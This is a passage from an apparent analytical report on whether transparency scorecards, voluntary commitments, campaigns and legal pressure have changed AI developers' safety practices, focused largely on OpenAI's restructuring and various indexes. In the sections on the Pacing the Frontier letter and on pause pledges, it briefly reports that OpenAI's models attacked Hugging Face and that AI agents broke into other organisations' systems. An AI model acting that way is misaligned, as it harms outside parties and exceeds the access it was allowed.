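Companies may have disclosed more because the 2023 results embarrassed them, or simply because someone asked. Bommasani and colleagues describe an earlier audit of face recognition that shows how to separate these explanations. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and found that they worked much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' products, along with products from Amazon and Kairos. The first three companies had narrowed the gap considerably, while Amazon and Kairos had gaps about as large as the others had started with. This is good evidence that the first audit caused the improvement.

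In the 2024 Transparency Index, the eight developers that had been scored before averaged only about one point more than the six newcomers. Being asked for a report therefore seems to have mattered more than having received a low score. The comparison is imperfect because the newcomers could have read the 2023 results and prepared for the questions. It also leaves out Cohere and Inflection, which had 2023 scores but declined to take part again. Inflection had been one of the three lowest scorers.

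Some developers also told the team that they had taken part because customers wanted to know more about their products. Others said they already told customers much more than they could tell the public.

#### Why the average fell in 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reported that the average score had dropped from 58 to about 41 and concluded that the earlier progress had largely reversed. Most of the drop came from scoring different companies. The average for the nine companies scored in both rounds fell only from 55 to 49. The five that left after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four that replaced them (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22.

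The team also got its information differently. Only seven companies wrote their own reports in 2025, half as many as the year before, so the team compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Those six companies scored about half as much as the rest. Outsiders cannot find information that a company has never published, but companies that decline to write a report are probably less open anyway. On the six questions that depend on something anyone can look up, such as whether the model's weights are available, companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others averaged 3.5.

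Seven companies wrote their own reports in both years. Their average score fell only from 56 to 54, even though the team had replaced 55 of the questions and left just nine unchanged. Some of the revised questions were stricter. For example, a company could at first earn a point by loosely describing what its model could do, but later had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

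These averages hide large differences between companies. IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the Index's history, and Writer rose from 56 to 72. Mistral, a French developer, fell from 55 to 18. Six companies have scores from all three rounds:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
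| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024, but named no supplier in 2025. It also described in some detail how it enforced its usage rules for GPT-4, but said much less about enforcement for its later model o3. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. These examples are better evidence of growing secrecy than the fall in the average, because each compares what the same company disclosed on the same subject.

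The 2025 round also offers a cleaner test of whether the Index gets companies to disclose more, because it compares the same companies on the same questions only weeks or months apart. The team sent each company its provisional score and invited a reply. Companies then clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 questions, and the average score rose by 9.7 points. Some of the gain came from better explanations of existing facts, but it is hard to think of anything other than the Index that would have prompted so many replies.

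#### Who wants a high score?

The top three companies in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want to know more about a model because they take on some of its risks when they build it into their own products. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy for this reason. But having business customers does not guarantee openness, since Amazon, which the team also classes as selling to businesses, scored only 39.

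Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and scored between 31 and 46. The team interprets this to mean that large developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. If so, they have little incentive to rise above the middle of the table, and further rounds of the Index will not raise these companies' scores much.

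Companies gave various reasons for withholding information. One that declined to take part said it was not an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. Anthropic answered 27 of the questions by saying the information was proprietary. Google argued that publishing exact figures for computing power could help competitors and malicious users work out its methods. This concern is reasonable for some technical details, but it does not explain why a company would stop describing how it enforces its own rules.

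### Checking the White House promises

The White House commitments that AI companies began signing in 2023 covered more than openness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The study turned 30 phrases from the eight commitments into yes-or-no tests and scored companies only on what they had published themselves by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 76% of the time, compared with 89% in the 2025 Transparency Index. The promises were often worded too vaguely to establish what would count as keeping them.

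The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%.

Companies did best when publishing information also helped them sell their products. All sixteen reported what their models could do, but only Google and Inflection published evidence that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, but many companies got full marks only because they did not make models that produce images or sound.

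A company could score zero on a promise it had kept, because the companies had agreed to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, but not to publish proof that they had kept their other commitments. They may also have good security reasons for not describing how they protect their models' weights. A company could also get a point without doing well. Meta got one for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

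The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023. The first signatories may have scored higher because they were already doing more before they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as success and require companies to publish it, perhaps in a report six months later.

A scorecard may have made a difference to the protection of model weights. In the 2025 Transparency Index, eight of the thirteen companies described their measures against theft. Wan and colleagues, who had corresponded with the companies, say that some did so because of the Index. However, comparing the Index's figures with those from the earlier study exaggerates the change, because only six companies appear in both, and four of those had already published something on the subject by the end of 2024.

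### The Seoul Tracker

The Midas Project built its Seoul Tracker to check whether AI companies had kept their Seoul summit promises, which were due on 10 February 2025. It graded each of the sixteen original signatories on the quality of its framework and, where there was evidence, on whether the company followed it. Anthropic got the best grade, a B−, and six companies failed (The Midas Project, 2025). Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly met every part of the commitment. Even the better frameworks had vague risk thresholds, although OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's addressed serious dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

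Johnston wrote that the frameworks and the companies' compliance with them were much worse than he had hoped. He saw little urgency or rigour, though many supporters of frameworks had expected a race to the top. Others had hoped that companies would try different safety practices so that legislators could later adopt the best ones, but Johnston found that the frameworks differed mostly in how vague they were. He asked readers not to take the grades too seriously, calling them "one opinionated take", but hoped they would show outsiders that some frameworks were less credible than others.

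By METR's count, six of the sixteen companies had still not published a framework ten months after the deadline, despite the bad publicity. It is hard to say whether the tracker influenced any of the others, because they also faced new rules in the European Union and California. A low grade might even make a company more reluctant to sign the next set of promises.

### The rise and end of AI Lab Watch

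Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024 as an unfunded, one-person project. He listed things that developers should do to make AI safer and scored several companies on how many they did. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum were enthusiastic, and one said that people had discussed such a site for a long time but nobody had been willing to do the work of making it.

Another reader asked how the site was supposed to change anything. Stein-Perlman replied that he had originally wanted public attention, but had realised weeks before the launch that he was not on track to get it. He launched the site anyway, largely to get feedback on whether to continue and what it should be for. He wrote that even a thousand times as much attention would still have been little. Readers suggested a simpler version that people could share on social media. He thought a scorecard for the public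 would need criteria that more people agreed with, less focus on extreme risks, recognised experts to do the scoring and the backing of a credible organisation. He expected someone else to produce one soon.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has rated developers on how well they manage risk. Its ratings largely overlap with the Seoul Tracker's, since both rely heavily on companies' published frameworks.

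Stein-Perlman also had trouble scoring practices that weren't public. A reader pointed out that Google probably had better security than OpenAI or Anthropic, because it had far more experience protecting valuable information. Stein-Perlman agreed, but could not find objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture the difference. A company with good security and few public documents could therefore score lower than one with weaker security that published more about it.

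Stein-Perlman rebuilt the site in 2025. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked why it then had so many numbers. Another called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 37% or 50% meant. Stein-Perlman answered that the numbers conveyed a lot of real information and that he knew of no better alternative. He also started a second site analyzing companies' tests for dangerous capabilities, and believed that almost no one else had published such an analysis.

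In September 2025 he stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch. Nothing in his account suggests that a developer changed its conduct because of the site. But this is weak evidence about whether scorecards can work, because the site reached few of the customers, investors or officials who might have put pressure on a company. It may have been more useful to specialists, who could look up what each developer had promised and done.

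### Are the graded companies any safer?

The Future of Life Institute has attracted much more attention with its AI Safety Index. An independent panel of experts grades each company from A to F, based on the company's published documents and survey answers. The first edition, in 2024, covered six companies. According to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, Anthropic got a C, Meta got an F, and the others got a D+ or lower. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said the purpose was "not to shame anybody".

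The table compares grades from two editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). By July 2026 the index covered nine companies and had 37 indicators in six areas. "Existential safety" refers to how a company prepares for AI that could threaten human survival.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
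|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | D− | F |

Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved. Four got worse, including OpenAI, and the other three stayed the same. But a panel may expect more from companies as their models become more powerful, so a company's grade can fall because its precautions failed to keep up with its technology, even if it did not drop any of them.

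All nine companies did better on information sharing than on existential safety. Companies have responded to the index by sharing more information. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that companies got only Ds and Fs on existential safety in that edition. They got only Ds and Fs again seven months later.

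A developer can also rise in the rankings while weakening its safety commitments. Meta moved from sixth place to fourth between the two editions, partly because xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Yet the reviewers listed Meta among four developers that had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The other three were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the four companies with the highest grades had all retreated from a promise that is among the most expensive for a developer to keep.

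eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model will perform. They combine technical matters with governance and transparency, and a company can improve its transparency without touching its models.

Outsiders can learn little about safety even from the information that companies publish. In the 2025 Transparency Index, twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Three reported how well their safeguards worked, and none gave outsiders what they would need to repeat those tests. Wan and colleagues point out that good test results help sell a model, while a published list of its risks could be used against the company in court.

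Scorecards may have more effect through lawmakers and campaigners than on the companies directly. Wan and colleagues say that the European Union's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress both drew on the 2023 Transparency Index. Ranking Digital Rights publishes an older scorecard on technology companies' respect for privacy and free expression. A researcher who interviewed companies and campaigners concluded that the 2018 edition had given social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use.

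The face recognition audits remain the best example of a public rating that changed a product. The auditors tested the products themselves, so a company could not improve its result by writing a better report. Outsiders can test released AI models in a similar way, for instance by publishing how often a chatbot gives dangerous instructions and then testing the next version, but they cannot test a developer's internal security or its unreleased models.

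## What have campaigns and petitions against AI developers achieved?

Campaigns against AI developers have mostly won statements and documents. The main exception is OpenAI's corporate restructuring, where campaigners and former employees appealed to two state attorneys general who could have taken the company to court. OpenAI also withdrew a threat against its former employees soon after the press exposed it. No campaign is known to have changed how a developer tests its models or decides to release them.

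### Cognition's missing safety policy

The Midas Project chose Cognition as its first target in 2024, when the company was less than a year old but had already raised hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of $2 billion. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, can browse the web, write code and run it on its own. The Midas Project had found no safety policy from the company, which had not answered its emails. The group thought a company selling such a product should at least test it for dangerous abilities before release, and asked Cognition to publish a policy explaining how it would do so.

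Supporters could sign a petition, post about the campaign on social media, or email and call people with a stake in the company. The website where The Midas Project organised this kind of work had about 60 users by late 2024.

Within months, Cognition published an acceptable use policy, which limits what customers may do with its product. Campaigners had wanted a policy that set requirements for Cognition itself, and as far as outsiders know, the company did not change its testing. Johnston counted the document as a response to the campaign, and he may be right. But software companies often publish such policies as they take on more customers, so Cognition might have done so anyway.

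The Midas Project also helped lead a petition against OpenAI in 2024 because it thought the company was slowly abandoning its original safety and nonprofit mission. That December, OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business, so the petition failed to change the company's direction.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI gave way much faster over the non-disparagement agreements that put departing employees' vested equity (shares they had already earned) at risk. After Kokotajlo went public in May 2024, reporters obtained some company documents. Altman wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that he had not known about the threat. Documents bearing his signature gave the company broad power over employees' shares.

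OpenAI changed its policy within the month. It took the non-disparagement clauses out of its standard departure papers and said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. It also released former employees from their promises not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual. The company said it was "incredibly sorry" that it was only then changing the wording.

Press exposure may well have been the cause here. The change came quickly, no new law had passed, and OpenAI's leaders and products stayed the same. Staff anger probably helped, because current employees could expect to be asked to sign the same papers when they left. OpenAI's lawyers may also have worried about the agreements. That summer, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, that the agreements discouraged people from reporting violations of the law.

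The change also cost OpenAI no money, since by its own account it had never cancelled anyone's equity and was giving up only the threat to do so. Keeping the threat would have made it harder to hire people.

Former employees of a private company often have to wait for an organised sale, called a tender offer, before they can turn their shares into cash. A group of senators asked OpenAI to promise that it would not exclude its critics from these sales. OpenAI replied by repeating that it had never cancelled vested equity, which did not address whether critics could take part in the sales.

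Still, the reversal changed what OpenAI did as well as what it wrote. It may also have made later campaigns possible. Nine former employees signed an open letter against the company's restructuring the following year, and some might not have signed if their shares had been at risk.

### Late safety reports

Critics have also complained when developers release a model before publishing the safety information they promised. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI originally promised a public scorecard with a risk level for each category of danger. When the company released GPT-4o in May 2024, it said only that the model was no higher than "medium" in any category. After one critic repeatedly pointed this out, OpenAI added a scorecard to its website, but the scorecard gave only the model's overall level.

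The critic complained again in August, and five days later OpenAI published a full system card with the missing levels and its test results. OpenAI must already have been working on the card, because a company can hardly write and approve a document like that in five days. Earlier complaints may have sped up the work, or OpenAI may simply have finished it late.

Google had a similar dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report. That summer PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, protested outside Google DeepMind's office in London. British legislators then accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul promises and asked it to publish future reports on time.

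Google had already published its report when the protesters gathered, so they could influence only later releases. Google published a model card with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, but California's SB 53 was in force by then and is at least as good an explanation as the protest. The dispute over Deep Think that month also suggests that the protest had not settled the question of when a report is due.

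### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and any profits above a cap would go to the nonprofit.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The new company would run the whole business. The nonprofit would own shares in it and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

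OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) gives the company's reasons for changing its structure. Training GPT-3 had taken more than 17,000 times as much computing power as training GPT-1 two years earlier, and donations could not pay for growth like that. Many investors had turned OpenAI down because it could not offer them ordinary shares. Those who did invest had made their money conditional on OpenAI changing its structure soon. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year, and Google $75 billion. OpenAI argued that if it could not keep up, companies with no charitable mission would control AGI.

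The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2025) answered that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It argued that building AGI was only one way to pursue that purpose, so competition from other companies could not justify giving up the nonprofit's control. The group quoted Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he listed nonprofit control and the profit cap among the safeguards that kept OpenAI focused on its mission, and asked why these safeguards had become obstacles a year later. It also argued that no amount of money would serve the nonprofit's purpose as well as control over one of the world's leading AI companies.

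Much of this argument depends on whether investors would have abandoned OpenAI if it had stayed under nonprofit control. If they had, the nonprofit might have ended up controlling a company that no longer mattered. OpenAI ultimately kept a weaker form of nonprofit control, and the investors stayed.

#### An appeal to the attorneys general

Campaigners had unusual leverage over OpenAI because it was a charity. It had registered as a nonprofit in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit (in OpenAI's case, everyone). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Either attorney general could have asked a court to intervene.

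Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review of OpenAI's plan on 9 October 2024, after news of it leaked but before the company announced it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), her office hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to analyse the plan, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

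Around the start of 2025, Johnston made an online form that helped people write to both attorneys general. He pointed out that the attorneys general were elected and seemed to get very few such letters. He did not expect them to block the restructuring, but thought that close scrutiny could significantly affect the final deal.

On 9 April a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations joined in, petitioning Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Later that month Not For Private Gain sent both attorneys general its open letter, which argued that the nonprofit should keep control however much money it was offered. More than 30 experts signed it, according to Goldman, including the nine former OpenAI employees. Three signatories had won Nobel prizes. The signatories asked the attorneys general to demand an explanation from OpenAI and to stop the restructuring, so that the nonprofit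 would keep its control and the other safeguards.

OpenAI was also under pressure from Musk, a competitor. He was suing to stop the plan, with support from Meta, and had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets.

#### The company changes its plan

On 5 May, twelve days after the press reported on the open letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The rest of the plan was largely the same, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation, and investors would get ordinary shares with no cap on their profits.

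A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) told the attorneys general that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction", but that OpenAI had published too few details to judge it. The nonprofit's control could mean running the company, as it had until then, or only choosing its directors. The campaign continued while the attorneys general negotiated.

On 18 June The Midas Project and another nonprofit, the Tech Oversight Project, released The OpenAI Files, which draws on hundreds of sources. They called it the "most comprehensive collection to date" of documented concerns about OpenAI, Fortune (2025) reported. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) accused Altman of repeatedly lying to board members and argued that the restructuring would weaken OpenAI's legal obligations to the public.

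The OpenAI Files came out six weeks after the reversal, so they cannot have caused it. They may have helped shape the final terms. Not For Private Gain later cited their section on conflicts of interest when it questioned whether all of OpenAI's "independent" directors were independent. But the final agreement lets OpenAI's board decide who counts as independent, so the attorneys general did not fully resolve that concern.

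In August the same campaigners wrote to OpenAI itself. Encode AI (2025) reported that more than 100 people and groups had signed, including the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the actor Stephen Fry. Helen Toner, who was on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, also signed, according to Futurism. The signatories demanded answers to seven questions, including whether OpenAI would keep its legal duty to put humanity before profit. OpenAI sent subpoenas to several of its critics the same month.

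#### The final terms

The attorneys general announced at the end of October that they would not oppose the restructuring. In return they got about 20 commitments from OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the outcome with the old structure and the first proposal:

| Safeguard | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
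| The mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| The nonprofit has control | Yes, it manages the business | No | It appoints the company's directors and can veto safety decisions |
| Attorneys general have oversight | Yes | No | Yes, over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
| Most directors are independent | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| The nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No |
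| OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and help it instead | Yes | Not by default | Yes |
| The nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | About 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |

The most important power in the agreement signed with the California Attorney General (2025) is that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and see the same information. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

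OpenAI also has to publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. Its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every three months. The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or ownership, and pay for any experts he needs to review the change. Neither side can end the agreement alone.

These powers have gaps. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, but other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any year with a two-thirds vote. They could use that vote to remove directors who seemed to care too much about the mission. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project is in its Charter, a statement of principles, but not in the new company's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain says the promise would have to be in the certificate to be legally binding.

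The nonprofit's financial gain was smaller than the increase in the value of its stake. In January 2025 the press reported a planned stake of about $30 billion, and the nonprofit ended up with shares worth $130 billion, but part of that increase came from OpenAI becoming more valuable. The share of the company reported in January would have been worth roughly $44 billion to $96 billion by October, so only $34 billion to $86 billion of the final amount came from a larger share. The nonprofit also lost its right to all profits above the cap. Outsiders cannot calculate what that right was worth because OpenAI has not published the details of the cap.

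The nonprofit's right to extra shares might work against safety. The nonprofit receives them only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain points out that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when its committee decides whether to hold back a model.

Other critics thought the attorneys general had settled for too little. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported complaints that the deal was full of holes. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board had tried to assert itself at least once, by dismissing Altman in 2023, but he was back within days. Musk's lawyer called the agreement "hastily arranged" and promised to keep fighting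 it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). By then, Jennings had been reviewing the plan for more than a year.

#### Who changed OpenAI's mind?

Accounts differ somewhat on why OpenAI decided to keep its nonprofit in control. OpenAI (2025) said it made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and holding discussions with the attorneys general. Ten days later it told Bonta that the April petition, which came from a group of civic leaders, contained "serious misconceptions" and made the same arguments as OpenAI's competitors. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, and its announcement does not mention the campaigners. Not For Private Gain says the attorneys general "extracted" the concessions, but also thanks the former employees, other advocates and everyone who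 signed its letter. Fortune (2025) described opposition from regulators, safety advocates, competitors and Musk.

The official review was already six months old when Not For Private Gain wrote its letter, so the campaigners did not start it. Jennings says she wanted from the beginning to protect the mission and the nonprofit's control. If so, the campaigners were asking for something she already intended to get. But she said this after the deal, and people tend to remember their original aims as closer to what they achieved than they were.

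Musk may have influenced the outcome in a way he did not intend. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to let it block a hostile takeover. OpenAI's leaders were therefore already considering something close to the eventual compromise two months before the open letter, for reasons that had little to do with safety. Not For Private Gain mentions the report in a footnote to its statement.

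OpenAI could also give way on control without losing its investors. Altman said the revised plan worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's computing services. As the incentive gradient model predicts, OpenAI did not give way on the profit cap or the nonprofit's right to govern AGI, where concessions would probably have cost investors far more.

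The best evidence for the campaigners' influence is that the attorneys general restored safeguards that the campaigners' letter had listed and OpenAI's proposal had not mentioned. These included a majority of independent directors and the promise to stop competing with a safer project. A lawyer in Jennings's office later called the Charter, which contains that promise, "one of the key concessions that we got". Jennings's staff could have found these points by themselves, but the letter had already set them out, with quotations from OpenAI's leaders.

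The attorneys general were almost certainly indispensable. OpenAI needed them not to object, and it was in a hurry because investors had made their money conditional on the restructuring. The attorneys general could therefore threaten a costly delay, which few of a developer's critics can do. Public pressure probably did more to improve the terms than to bring about the negotiation, much as Johnston had predicted. It may also have made a weak deal harder for the two attorneys general to accept, since both were elected officials.

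Bonta also had other interests to consider. He approved the plan "after a heavy lobbying campaign", according to the Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025). The first term of his agreement with OpenAI keeps the company's headquarters in California, and the agreement's introduction mentions the thousands of jobs the company provides there. An official who has to weigh jobs and tax revenue against safety may settle for less than campaigners want.

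In August, many of the same people sent OpenAI a letter about the same restructuring, which the company had no legal duty to answer. In November the campaigners were still asking it to publish the terms of the nonprofit's right to extra shares and a September 2024 document defining the safety committee's powers. The attorneys general, who could block the deal, got a binding promise of annual reports. This comparison is only a rough test of what legal power adds, because the requests were not identical.

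Campaigners can't easily repeat this success with other developers. Google and Meta have always been ordinary companies, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no charity controlling it, so no attorney general can tell them that they are neglecting a charitable purpose.

#### Has OpenAI behaved differently?

The agreement changed OpenAI's legal structure, but there is little sign so far that it has changed how the company makes safety decisions. Its effect depends largely on whether the safety committee has the time and information to disagree with the company's managers. In November 2025 the committee had four part-time members and no permanent staff. Tyler Whitmer, an organiser of Not For Private Gain, called on OpenAI to hire staff for the committee.

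In September 2026 Not For Private Gain reported early signs that the nonprofit was supervising the company less closely than the agreements intended. It also suspected that the nonprofit lacked the staff and access it needed. The group acknowledged that much of the relevant information was not public. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish a committee that privately persuaded managers to delay a model from one that did nothing.

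OpenAI promised that within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not sit on the company's board. It kept that promise, but the two boards still consist mostly of the same people.

### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter of their own, Pacing the Frontier (2026). It warned that AI systems might soon do most AI research, and that their abilities could then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control them. Competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, and no tools exist to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

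The letter had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the number soon passed 1,200. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists senior signatories, including Amodei and four other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Staff from Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines also signed, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*. Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier, helped to organise the letter.

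OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it almost at once. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic said it was glad to see such broad agreement, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply.

These endorsements required very little of the companies. The letter asks the government to prepare for a slowdown that might be needed later, and does not ask any developer to slow down now. This allowed people with very different views to sign, as thezvi argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post supporting the letter. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had objected to the subpoenas, signed but wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately slowing AI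 would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

The letter is also hard to describe as pressure on Anthropic, because the company's chief executive signed it. Even a purely self-interested company might support the request, since any resulting rule would also bind its rivals.

The letter may be more useful as a way for people to learn that others share their concerns. John Schulman, a founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. An employee who worries about the speed of progress may say nothing for fear of being alone, but has less to fear after seeing hundreds of colleagues sign. Managers also learn that their rivals' senior staff share the concern, which makes it a little easier to believe that a rival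 would agree to slow down too.

About a week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. Altman said in a podcast interview the same week as the letter that the industry might have to slow down so that society could prepare. Gold links his remark to the attack. OpenAI would probably have welcomed such a letter less warmly a month earlier.

Altman, Hassabis and Musk later supported a call to slow the most advanced development, and some developers paused parts of their training after further incidents with their own models. The incidents are a more likely cause of both than the letter. Schulman had hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved, but a company can endorse that idea without working on it.

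### The outcomes compared

Successful campaigns are easier to find than failed ones, because companies usually announce their concessions, but neither side tends to publicise a petition that was ignored. The true success rate is therefore probably lower than the table suggests.

| Campaign | Ask | Response | Time to response | Other possible causes | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition, 2024 | A policy on testing for dangerous abilities | An acceptable use policy | Months | The ordinary needs of a growing business | Written policy, but not the one requested |
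| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | An end to threats against departing critics | OpenAI dropped the clauses and released most former staff | Days to weeks | Legal risk, anger among staff | Written policy and practice |
| GPT-4o's missing scorecard, 2024 | Risk levels for each category | OpenAI published them | About three months | OpenAI may already have planned to publish | One document |
| Petition on OpenAI's mission, 2024 | A return to its safety and nonprofit mission | OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control | None | None needed | Nothing |
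| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Continued nonprofit control and other safeguards | OpenAI kept part of the nonprofit's control | 12 days to the reversal, six months to the final terms | The official review, Musk's takeover bid, investors' acceptance | Legal structure, with little visible change in practice |
| Open letter to OpenAI, August 2025 | Seven demands for information about the restructuring | Important details still secret three months later | None on those details | The annual reports came from the attorneys general | Little |
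| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Safety reports on time | Google published a model card with a later model | Months | California's SB 53 | Unclear |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Government support for tools to slow AI | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | About a day | The attack on Hugging Face | Public statements |

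## Do safety promises survive when they become costly?

Developers have mostly kept the safety promises that were easy to keep, but have loosened or dropped several difficult ones, sometimes before they took effect. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, and it seems to have faced few consequences. Later that year, though, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

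### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then rules. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause development and release until they were. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes Anthropic's commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

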